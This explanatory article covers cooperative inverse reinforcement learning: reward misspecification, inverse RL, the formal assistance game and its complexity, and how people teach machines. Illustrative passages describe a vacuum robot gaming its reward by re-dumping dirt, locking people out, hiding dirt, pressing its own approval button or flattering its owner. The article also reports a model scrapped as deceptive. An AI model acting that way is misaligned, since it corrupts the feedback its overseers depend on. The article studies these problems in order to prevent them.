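# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the real world as a game whose scoring rule only people know

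## Acting for people without a written goal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), or the assistance game, is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together towards what the person wants, when only the person knows what that is. Both receive the same reward. The machine starts out unsure what earns it, and has to learn from what the person does while also being useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is, roughly, how to get an autonomous system to act for what people value. The paper calls the two players the human, H, and the robot, R. R can be any AI system, with or without a body, so "assistant" is a better word than "robot".

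### Rewards, policies and a vacuum cleaner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. Take a vacuum robot in a one-room flat. At each time step the world is in some *state*, which here means that the floor is either dirty or clean. The robot picks an *action*, such as sucking up the dirt, tipping its dustbag onto the floor, or sitting still. The action may change the state, and the robot receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "if dirty, suck; if clean, sit still". If the robot sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps from now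 is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Somebody still has to write the reward down. One point for each time the robot sucks up dirt sounds sensible, and it fails badly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the floor starts dirty. The tidy policy earns one point at once and nothing afterwards. A robot that sucks up the dirt, tips it out and sucks it up again earns a point every second step, which makes 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ and so on, or about 5.3 in all. So the best policy under this reward is to clean up the same dirt for ever. (The robot comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, by way of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; the numbers are only an illustration.)

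The obvious fix is to give the robot a point for every step that ends with a clean floor. The tidy policy then scores 10, while the dumping policy still scores 5.3. This works until the robot has more actions to choose from. If it can also control the door, locking the family out becomes a good way to keep the floor clean.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that it is too hard to write out by hand the behaviour that steers a robot reliably through a cluttered room. Engineers instead write a goal and let a general optimiser find the behaviour, much as a programmer leaves the machine code to a compiler. This causes problems when the goal leaves something out. For example, recommendation systems that maximise engagement have drawn criticism for promoting polarising and addictive content. On Hadfield-Menell's account, the machine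 learning worked, since the systems were good at the objective they had. The problem grows with more capable systems, because people give them more consequential work and because they are better at finding gaps between the stated goal and the intended one.

Hadfield-Menell supports that argument mathematically, showing that under general conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete statement of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. This happens because the listed and unlisted goals share resources, so whatever goes into the listed goals is taken from the unlisted ones.

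The worry about giving machines the wrong goals is nearly as old as the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, reproduces his passage about machines that learn war games. Wiener wrote that if the rules for victory differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may well "win a nominal victory on points" while losing everything the country cares about, possibly including its survival.

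Russell thinks no amount of care in drafting a reward function would be enough. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that nobody can include every goal, exception and caveat in one and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

### Reading the reward off behaviour

If people cannot write the reward down, perhaps a machine can infer it from what they do. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward, while IRL looks for the reward behind observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good or nearly so. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) then described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and derived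 three algorithms for finding such a reward, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The set of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour is always large. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Somebody who makes coffee every morning might want the caffeine or the warmth, or might just like the ritual. IRL methods therefore need some extra principle for choosing among the candidates, such as prior probabilities over rewards.

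Even with that settled, IRL alone does not produce a helpful machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the obvious approach, in which the machine watches the human, infers the reward and then acts on it.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the first problem with coffee. Human behaviour, especially in the morning, gives strong evidence of a desire for coffee. A machine that infers this desire and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself, and might compete with its owner for it. The fix is to give the machine one objective that never changes, to maximise reward *for the human*, so that it brings the coffee to the person. Learning then affects only the machine's knowledge of what that reward is.

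The second flaw, which is harder to see and to fix, is that IRL assumes the observed behaviour is an *expert demonstration*, meaning the best way to do the task if no learner were watching. But a person who makes coffee efficiently in front of a machine is teaching it rather badly. A sensible person would slow down, explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and say what to do about a pot left on the heating plate. The machine might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under supervision, even if the coffee is undrinkable. None of this fits in standard IRL, where the person does the task and the machine only watches.

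*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern and colleagues, 2014) had already described a machine that helps a person whose goal it cannot see, rather than only watching them. It treats the goal as a hidden part of the state, which makes the assistant's problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a special case of their own model, but stress that the two treat the person differently. In the 2014 model, the person is part of the environment and their behavior carries information, whereas in CIRL the person is a player who chooses actions and gains when the assistant understands. This gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without anyone having to write either into the reward.

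CIRL assumes that the assistant already aims to maximise the human's reward. In what economists call the *principal-agent problem*, an employer tries to set incentives so that an employee serves the employer's interests, which is hard largely because employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that in AI the misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because if anyone could state the correct reward, engineers could program it in. But when a system's aims come out of training, stating the correct reward may not be enough. Training only approximates the objective that the engineers chose, and the finished system may act on something else. CIRL describes how an assistant should behave once it has the right aim, but doesn't address how to produce such an assistant.

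### The real world as one more game

In 2021 DeepMind announced agents that had trained on hundreds of thousands of different games and could play games they had never seen. In an online discussion of the announcement, one commenter saw a natural link to CIRL. An agent would first gain general competence by playing many games. It would then treat the real world as another unfamiliar game, in which people decide the reward by their own judgement and the agent has to learn rules that nobody has stated.

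The commenter's brief, hopeful suggestion helps show what CIRL would have to do inside a larger system. The commenter did not argue that competence gained from games would fail to carry over, which is a separate objection that needs its own evidence.

Moufarek and Bolton (2026) of Google DeepMind describe much the same gap in *From Atari to EVE Online*, which looks back on fifteen years of the company's work with games. They write that its earlier systems showed AI could master any game given a clear objective and enough training, but that the real world lacks "scores and rule books". DeepMind has responded with an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language instead of trying to get a high score. The difficulty largely remains, because an instruction can leave out as much as a reward function can.

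Not knowing the rules is a different problem from not having a score. The rules determine what happens after each action, and a machine can learn much of that by trying things. Moufarek and Bolton mention MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play without knowing the rules, but it still had wins and points to learn from. Without a score, a machine can learn by experiment that moving the vase breaks it, but not whether anyone minds, unless someone's reaction shows it.

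CIRL covers one of the two parts of the commenter's picture, the missing score. In the 2016 model, the human and the assistant both see the state of the world, and the model specifies how the world responds to their actions. The only thing the assistant cannot observe is the *reward parameter*, θ, which determines what the human wants. The other part is the missing rule book for how the world works, and general competence would have to make up for that.

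It also matters what "people decide the reward" means, because the phrase has two readings, and they lead to different machines.

On one reading, people award the points. Suppose the owner of the vacuum robot has an approval button, and the robot's task is to earn points, one for each press. The robot can earn them by cleaning well, but it may also earn them by hiding the dirt under the rug, and if it can reach the button, pressing it directly works better than either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, is vulnerable to a version of this problem, because an output can earn a high rating without deserving it.

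On the other reading, what people do is only evidence about a reward that the robot never sees. A press has no value in itself, but an owner who likes the result is more likely to press than one who doesn't, so a press should shift the robot's *belief*, its probabilities over the possible values of θ. If the robot presses the button itself, the press is equally probable under every θ, because it would have happened whatever the owner wanted. By Bayes' rule, the belief therefore does not change. The floor is still dirty, and if the owner dislikes robots that meddle with the button, the robot has also lost some reward.

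CIRL takes the second reading, which accounts for much of its appeal for safety. But the protection is only as good as the assistant's understanding of where its evidence comes from. A robot that mistook its own press for the owner's would treat it as evidence of what the owner wants. A robot that flattered its owner into pressing would need to know how flattery affects people to interpret the press correctly.

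Another reason the word "decide" fits CIRL a little awkwardly is that, in the 2016 model, θ is set before the first move and doesn't change. The human observes θ and acts on it. The original model doesn't cover people who make up their minds as they go along, or whose tastes change because of what the assistant does.

### Russell's position in 2026

Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, has since become sharply critical of the way people talk about alignment. OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. When the news site The Information interviewed Russell a week later, in early October 2026, he said of the decision, "I think it's about time" (*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*).

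According to a Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell claims to have been the first to use the term "alignment", in 2014, and now regrets it because it has led people to think that the only solution is to build machines that match us perfectly, know exactly what we want and help us get it. Russell considers that goal unattainable. Russell also thinks it is a mistake to see alignment as something engineers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

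Russell criticizes what the interview calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a person specifies an outcome, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. According to InternetUA, Russell grants that this worked well enough in laboratories, where a robot that could only move around and greet visitors had few ways to do harm. It fails when a system with many more options acts outside the laboratory. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and whose food and family turned to gold as well.

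Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* had earlier reported that Russell thought safe, aligned AI was possible, though not without regulation. This is compatible with Russell's later statement if the unattainable thing is a machine with a complete and correct account of what people want. For years, Russell has instead proposed machines that "know that they don't know what the objective is", as Russell puts it in the FAR.AI talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, and that must act in people's interests all the same. An assistance game is the formal version of that idea. Russell says in the talk that if machines solve the game, then under certain assumptions one can prove that the humans will be happy with the result.

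## How the game is defined and solved

An invented example illustrates the definition. An owner who has lost their voice lies on the sofa and wants the room either light or dark. A robot stands by the curtain cord. The owner can wave or keep still, and the robot can wait or pull the cord, which opens closed curtains and closes open ones. The game lasts two rounds.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple, an ordered list of ingredients: ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

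| Symbol | Meaning | In the curtain game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Curtains open, curtains closed |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Wave, keep still |
| Aᴿ | The assistant's actions | Pull the cord, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Pulling always works; waving moves nothing |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Wants light, wants dark |
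| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 if the round leaves the curtains as the owner wants them, minus 0.2 if the owner waves |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probabilities of each starting state and each θ | Curtains closed; light and dark equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so both rounds count equally |

(R followed by brackets is the reward function. Otherwise R is the assistant.)

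The game begins with a world state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. H sees both, while R knows P₀ but sees only the world state. In each round, the players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Both receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and T determines the next state. Later papers vary the timing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first so that the assistant can respond within the round.

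In the 2016 definition, the robot never sees the reward it earns, and its policy takes in only past states and actions. If the robot could read its score after leaving the curtains closed in round one, a point would mean that the owner wants dark and no point would mean light, so the owner would never need to wave. Without the score, the robot can learn what the owner wants only from the owner's behaviour.

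Suppose the robot waits in round one, and pulls the cord in round two only if the owner waved. An owner who wants light loses 0.2 by waving and gains a point in round two, for a total of 0.8, while keeping still would earn nothing. An owner who wants dark keeps still and earns 2. The average is 1.4. If the owner never waves, the robot has to guess, and no plan averages more than 1.

The shared reward alone therefore gives the person a reason to signal what they want and the robot a reason to watch. Signalling is worthwhile whenever the robot's better help adds more reward than the person gives up by signalling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with an example about paperclips and staples.

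### The best pair of policies

A solution consists of two policies. The human's policy, πᴴ, can use θ and everything that has happened so far. The assistant's policy, πᴿ, can use only what has happened so far. The value of the pair is the expected total reward,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

where the average runs over the starting draw from P₀ and any chance events along the way. Because both players receive the same reward, they have nothing to bargain over. The optimal pair is the one with the highest value.

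This is the best that the two could do if they agreed on a complete plan before H learned θ. In the curtain game, they would agree that a wave means "light" before the owner found out their own preference. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) points out that without such an agreement the reasoning never ends, because the robot needs a belief about the human's goal, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on. An agreed plan stops the regress, since both players know what each action means.

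Even if players can agree on a plan, finding the best one can be extremely hard when they act on different information. The general version of this problem is a *decentralised* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but make separate observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that Dec-POMDPs with a fixed horizon and two or more agents are NEXP-complete. No algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 5, exponential growth gives 2⁵, or 32, steps, while doubly exponential growth gives 2 to the power 2⁵, or more than four billion. Ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. Single-agent POMDPs lie in between, as they are PSPACE-complete and the exact methods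 for them take exponential time in the worst case.

Bernstein and colleagues prove this difficulty by turning a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. Each agent sees the coordinates of one square on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one correct tiling. To avoid the penalty for every possible pair of squares, both policies must contain the same correct tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

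### One planner instead of two

CIRL games are easier to solve because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a method from control theory, developed by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, which replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only what both players see, and gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. R has no private information, so its rule is just an action. H's rule, δ, assigns an action to each possible θ.

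The coordinator doesn't know θ either, so its problem is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). There are |S|·|Θ| such pairs. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each agent had privately observed, which makes the number of possible hidden states exponentially larger.

The curtain game has two world states and two goals, hence four hidden states. The owner has two actions and there are two goals, so the coordinator can choose among 2² = 4 rules for the owner. With the robot's two actions, that makes eight choices in round one. Whatever the robot does in that round, it is right half the time, so only the owner's rule affects the total:

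| Owner's rule in round one | What the robot learns | Expected total over two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep still | Nothing | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Always wave | Nothing | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Wave if light | θ | 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4 |
| Wave if dark | θ | 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4 |

The robot learns by Bayes' rule. After seeing the human's action, it keeps the probability of each θ for which the rule δ prescribes that action, sets the others to zero, and rescales so that the total is 1. If the probability of light starts at 0.5, a wave raises it to 1 under the rule "wave if light" but leaves it unchanged under "always wave". What an action reveals therefore depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done under a different θ.

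The assistant therefore needs to remember only its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant uses only the current state and this belief, and the human uses those and θ. The human can work out the assistant's belief because both players saw the same evidence.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes the coordinator method as an exact reduction, one backed by a theorem. He also warns that a reduction valid for planning may be useless for learning. The coordinator computes its plan from T, P₀ and the list of possible θ. An agent that entered the real world as if it were an unfamiliar game, as the online commenter imagined, would start with none of these.

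### What remains hard

The single planner still has to work out what to do at every belief that play might lead to. With two goals, a belief is one number between 0 and 1, but with a thousand goals it is a point in a 999-dimensional space. Fisac and colleagues note that POMDPs are still PSPACE-complete, so the reduction doesn't make CIRL games tractable in general.

The other difficulty is the number of options the coordinator must choose among, which is |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| rules for the human, times |Aᴿ| actions for the assistant. With five human actions and ten goals, there are already almost ten million rules.

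Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this second difficulty in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A Bellman update, the basic step of planning backwards, computes what a plan is worth now from what its continuations are worth later. At each such step, the standard method tries every rule the human might follow. But because the human knows θ, the planner can fix what the assistant will do after each human action, then calculate the human's best action for each θ directly and ignore every other rule.

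The robot's plan from before is to wait, then pull the cord only after a wave. Under this plan, an owner who wants light gets 0.8 from waving and 0 from keeping still, while an owner who wants dark gets 0.8 from waving and 2 from keeping still. The planner finds the rule "wave if light" from these two comparisons, without evaluating the other three possible rules. In general, the planner's action set shrinks to size |Aᴿ|, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

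Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game in which the assistant must infer which meal the human wants. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, because doing nothing is also an option. The middle columns of the table follow from the formulas above, and the times are the averages they measured.

| Possible recipes | Planner's actions, standard | Planner's actions, new | Time, standard | Time, new |
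|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. Extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same idea into approximate planners, which handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states. Approximation reduces the reward, though. With four recipes and four ingredients, their planner averaged 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, out of 1 for the right meal. An unmodified planner of the same kind averaged 0.43.

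The update also drops the assumption that the human always picks the best action. The planner can use any human model that gives the probability of each action based on how good the actions are, including models of people who make mistakes. Someone still has to choose that model, and the 2018 games are much simpler than everyday life, where people might want far more than six recipes.

### When nobody has agreed a plan

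In the table of rules for the curtain game, "wave if light" and "wave if dark" tie for the best score, 1.4. An imaginary coordinator can pick either, but a real owner and robot have no coordinator. If the owner waves for light and the robot takes a wave to mean dark, the robot is wrong every time in round two, and the average score falls to 0.4. If each picks a convention by tossing a coin, they average 0.9, which is worse than never signalling.

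In Garrido-Merchán's general description of the *coordination problem*, treating a shared-reward game as one decision problem preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several best joint actions each player will choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction assumes that somebody can program both players to follow a set plan, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They leave the coordination problem to future work.

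People can often coordinate without agreeing on a plan first. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to ask for red would work equally well if both sides expected it, but people tend to match the colours. Such natural choices are called *focal points*, and an assistant that lacked people's sense of what is natural could miss them.

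Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a focal point from the task itself. In their example, a human adds a block to a half-built structure, and then a robot adds another. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. One possible goal requires both blocks at the side, while the other requires one at the side and one on top, placed by either player.

A person working alone towards the second goal has no reason to prefer starting with either block. If that person knows the robot is watching, they should start with the block on top, because a block at the side could mean either goal. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side as a sure sign of the first goal. Each player can work out this arrangement separately by starting from how a person would act alone and calculating one round of best responses. The arrangement earns the maximum score for either goal.

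Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works whenever the reasoning produces distinct signals for each goal and sending them carries no penalty. The curtain game doesn't meet both conditions. An owner acting alone would never wave, whatever they wanted, so the wave has no initial meaning.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a different model, in which the assistant fixes its policy at the start of each episode and the human sees it and responds. For example, the assistant unlocks some of the doors in a maze, and the human walks to a target that the assistant doesn't know. Because the assistant's policy is fixed, the human has an ordinary planning problem. The assistant never observes the reward, but it learns about it from the human's response and can choose the next layout partly to learn more.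 This works in the maze because a person can see which doors are unlocked. It would be much harder for a person to take in the complete policy of a general-purpose assistant.

Designers can also fix a model of how people behave and look for the best assistant for that model. This makes the problem a single-agent POMDP again, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use this approach for much larger games in *AssistanceZero*. The accuracy of the model then limits how well the assistant can help real people.

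### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

If the owner and the robot live together for years, they might learn each other's habits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game of this kind, where T now stands for the number of rounds. Every round has its own θ, as if the owner had a new wish about the curtains every evening. The human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Apart from what the players learn about each other's habits, nothing carries over from one round to the next.

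Unlike the 2016 robot, this assistant observes the reward it earns. If it misreads the wave, it will find out from its poor score within a few evenings. That makes the coordination problem much easier, but it assumes a reliable score, which is missing outside games.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, which is a fraction α of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus the total that the players earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players do at least α times as well as the best fixed pair.

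The main result is a pair of efficient algorithms, one for each player, with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best fixed pair would average 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. Regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players also share a code beforehand, the rate improves to √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average shortfall then takes four times as many rounds instead of sixteen.

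These are guarantees for very long games. With ten actions per player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about a trillion rounds, and the second after a few million. Actual play may improve much faster, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

The fraction 0.63 reflects the difficulty of the problem, not a weakness of these particular algorithms. Suppose the owner has three buttons and the assistant has hundreds of playlists, each suited to some of the owner's moods. The best plan assigns one playlist to each button so that the chosen playlists cover as many moods as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a fraction better than 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, is NP-hard in general.

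Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient learning method can beat 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. RP contains the problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors in one direction only, and few computer scientists expect it to equal NP. The limit holds even though the players want the same thing and the assistant can see its score. It applies to the worst cases, so a small or well-structured game may still allow a perfect solution.

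The guarantee also requires that the sequence of wishes be set before play begins. If an adversary can choose each new wish after seeing the players' past behaviour, then in some games with three possible wishes and two human actions, any learning method falls at least T/6 short of the best fixed pair. Real people don't choose their wishes to defeat the players, but the theorem does not cover people whose wishes change because of what the assistant does.

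The assistant runs a standard learning algorithm, with a separate copy for each human action, and needs to know only its own actions and rewards. The human's algorithm uses all the past wishes to compute a plan for both players, plays the human half, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. In the faster version, the human announces each change by performing a prearranged random string of actions, then spells out the assistant's new policy in the shared code. This would be easy for a program but unrealistic to expect of a human owner.

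## How people teach and assistants infer

In the curtain game, a wave only sends a message. Most of what people do around a machine also accomplishes something, so the same action has to both do the task and teach the machine. These two purposes conflict in the paperclips-and-staples example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

### Paperclips and staples

The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.49, for example, the human very slightly prefers staples. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely.

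The robot's turn is easier to analyse because the robot will learn nothing more, so it only has to maximise expected reward. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. Because this is linear in θ, the robot can calculate the expected reward by replacing θ with its mean estimate, m. The expected reward is 90(1 − m) for 90 staples, 90m for 90 paperclips, and 50 for 50 of each. So the robot should make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

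Suppose the human gives an expert demonstration, which here means making the most valuable pair of items. The human makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour infers from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its mean estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. This method, inverse reinforcement learning followed by acting on the mean, is the robot's best response to an expert demonstrator.

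The expert demonstration, however, is not the human's best response to that robot. A human who knows how the robot will react is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total value | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is at least as good as making only staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as making only paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. So the human should make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of only staples loses 0.02 on the human's turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

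The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in reply. The person now makes one of each for a range of θ values, but the mean of that range is still 0.5, and making two staples still indicates a low θ. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total in this game only slightly, from 69.0 with expert demonstrations to about 69.3, because the human's choice changes in only 11% of cases. But the example does prove that IRL's assumption about people can fail because a person is competent and wants the robot to do well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption.

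### A more instructive path

The gains can be much larger when there is more to teach. In a second test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid while the robot's learning algorithm observes. The robot then starts from a random square and moves on its own. The reward on a square depends on its distance from several known points, and θ sets how good or bad it is to be near each one.

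An expert demonstrator heads for the best square and stays there, which teaches the robot where that square is and little else. In the illustrated example, the instructive path visits both areas with high reward.

To find such a path, the program first works out the average mix of features that the robot would expect to see from someone with the true θ. Features here are measures of closeness to the known points. The program then picks the path τ that maximises

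φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalizes differences from the target mix φ_θ, and η sets the weight of teaching relative to immediate reward. Matching that mix teaches the robot because its algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, searches for a reward that would reproduce the features it observed.

They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random settings of θ, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus what it collected using its estimate. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in the thesis:

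| Demonstration | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Instructive | 0.2 | 4.3 |

The robot also has to assume some level of human rationality, and a moderate level worked best. If it assumes that the human moves at random, it learns nothing about θ from the path. If it assumes near-perfect behaviour, it expects only the best path, which is the same for many values of θ. If it allows for some imperfection, the human has more ways to show it which of those values is right.

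Of course, the "human" in this experiment was an algorithm with exact knowledge of how the robot learned. Real people would have to guess.

### What people do when someone is watching

People teach differently from how they act alone. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited 60 people online for a game on a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or cost two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some played only for points. The others also played for points, but knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

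People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm. Although the algorithm assumes that the paths come from someone just doing the task, it recovered the true rewards better from the paths meant for teaching.

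In a separate experiment, the reward was at one of three goal squares, and reaching that square would have been enough to reveal which one it was. People who were showing the goal still chose routes that distinguished it from the other two more often than people who were not showing it, on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials compared with 1.05.

Ho and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model of teaching. The learner watches a path and works out how probable each reward function is, assuming that the teacher is just doing the task. The teacher anticipates this inference and chooses paths in proportion to P(reward | path)^α, where P(reward | path) is the probability the learner would give the true reward function after seeing the path. A larger α means a more deliberate teacher. The same reasoning explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2. Random draws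 with replacement are equally likely to produce either set, but a learner who sees only 2s may conclude that "even number" means 2.

### Reading actions as messages

If people choose their actions partly to inform an assistant, the assistant can take that into account. Fisac and colleagues call such a human *pedagogic* and such an assistant *pragmatic*, by analogy with how listeners work out what speakers mean from what they chose to say. A *literal* assistant assumes the human is only carrying out the task.

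*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot assistant that watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. Suppose the assistant knows that the pavement is allowed and gives the grass a 50% chance, and the person takes the pavement. A literal human would do this half the time if grass is allowed and every time if it is not, so a literal assistant, which assumes such a human, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic human would have walked on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes a pedagogic human, therefore concludes that grass is forbidden, and so learns more from the same walk if its assumption is correct.

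This brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs from the previous section. To end the regress, Fisac and colleagues assume that the human picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action, and β measures how reliably the human picks better actions. But Q depends on what the robot will believe after seeing the action, and that belief depends on how probable the action was under each goal. The solution is a *fixed point*, a set of values at which the human's choices and the robot's interpretation agree. The researchers compute it one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the game.

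In a test on a simple cooking task, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. Both meals need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn the human waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers soup and helps to finish it. The literal robot sees the same moves and gets the goal wrong.

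In a game with four recipes, the pragmatic–pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time at β = 5, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a human who ignored what the robot was learning. With a very error-prone human (β = 1), the pairs succeeded only 29% and 24% of the time. The humans were all simulated and behaved as their robot partners assumed, so the comparison can't show how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching.

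### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can learn

A literal assistant sometimes leaves the person no way to get what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this in the block-building game from the previous section. The person wants either the wide shape (both blocks at the side) or the tall shape (one at the side, one on top). The robot initially assigns probability b to the wide shape.

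Their analysis uses four players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- H0 is a person who acts as if working alone.
- R1 is a literal robot, which assumes that it is watching H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic person, who anticipates how R1 will respond.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that it is watching H2.

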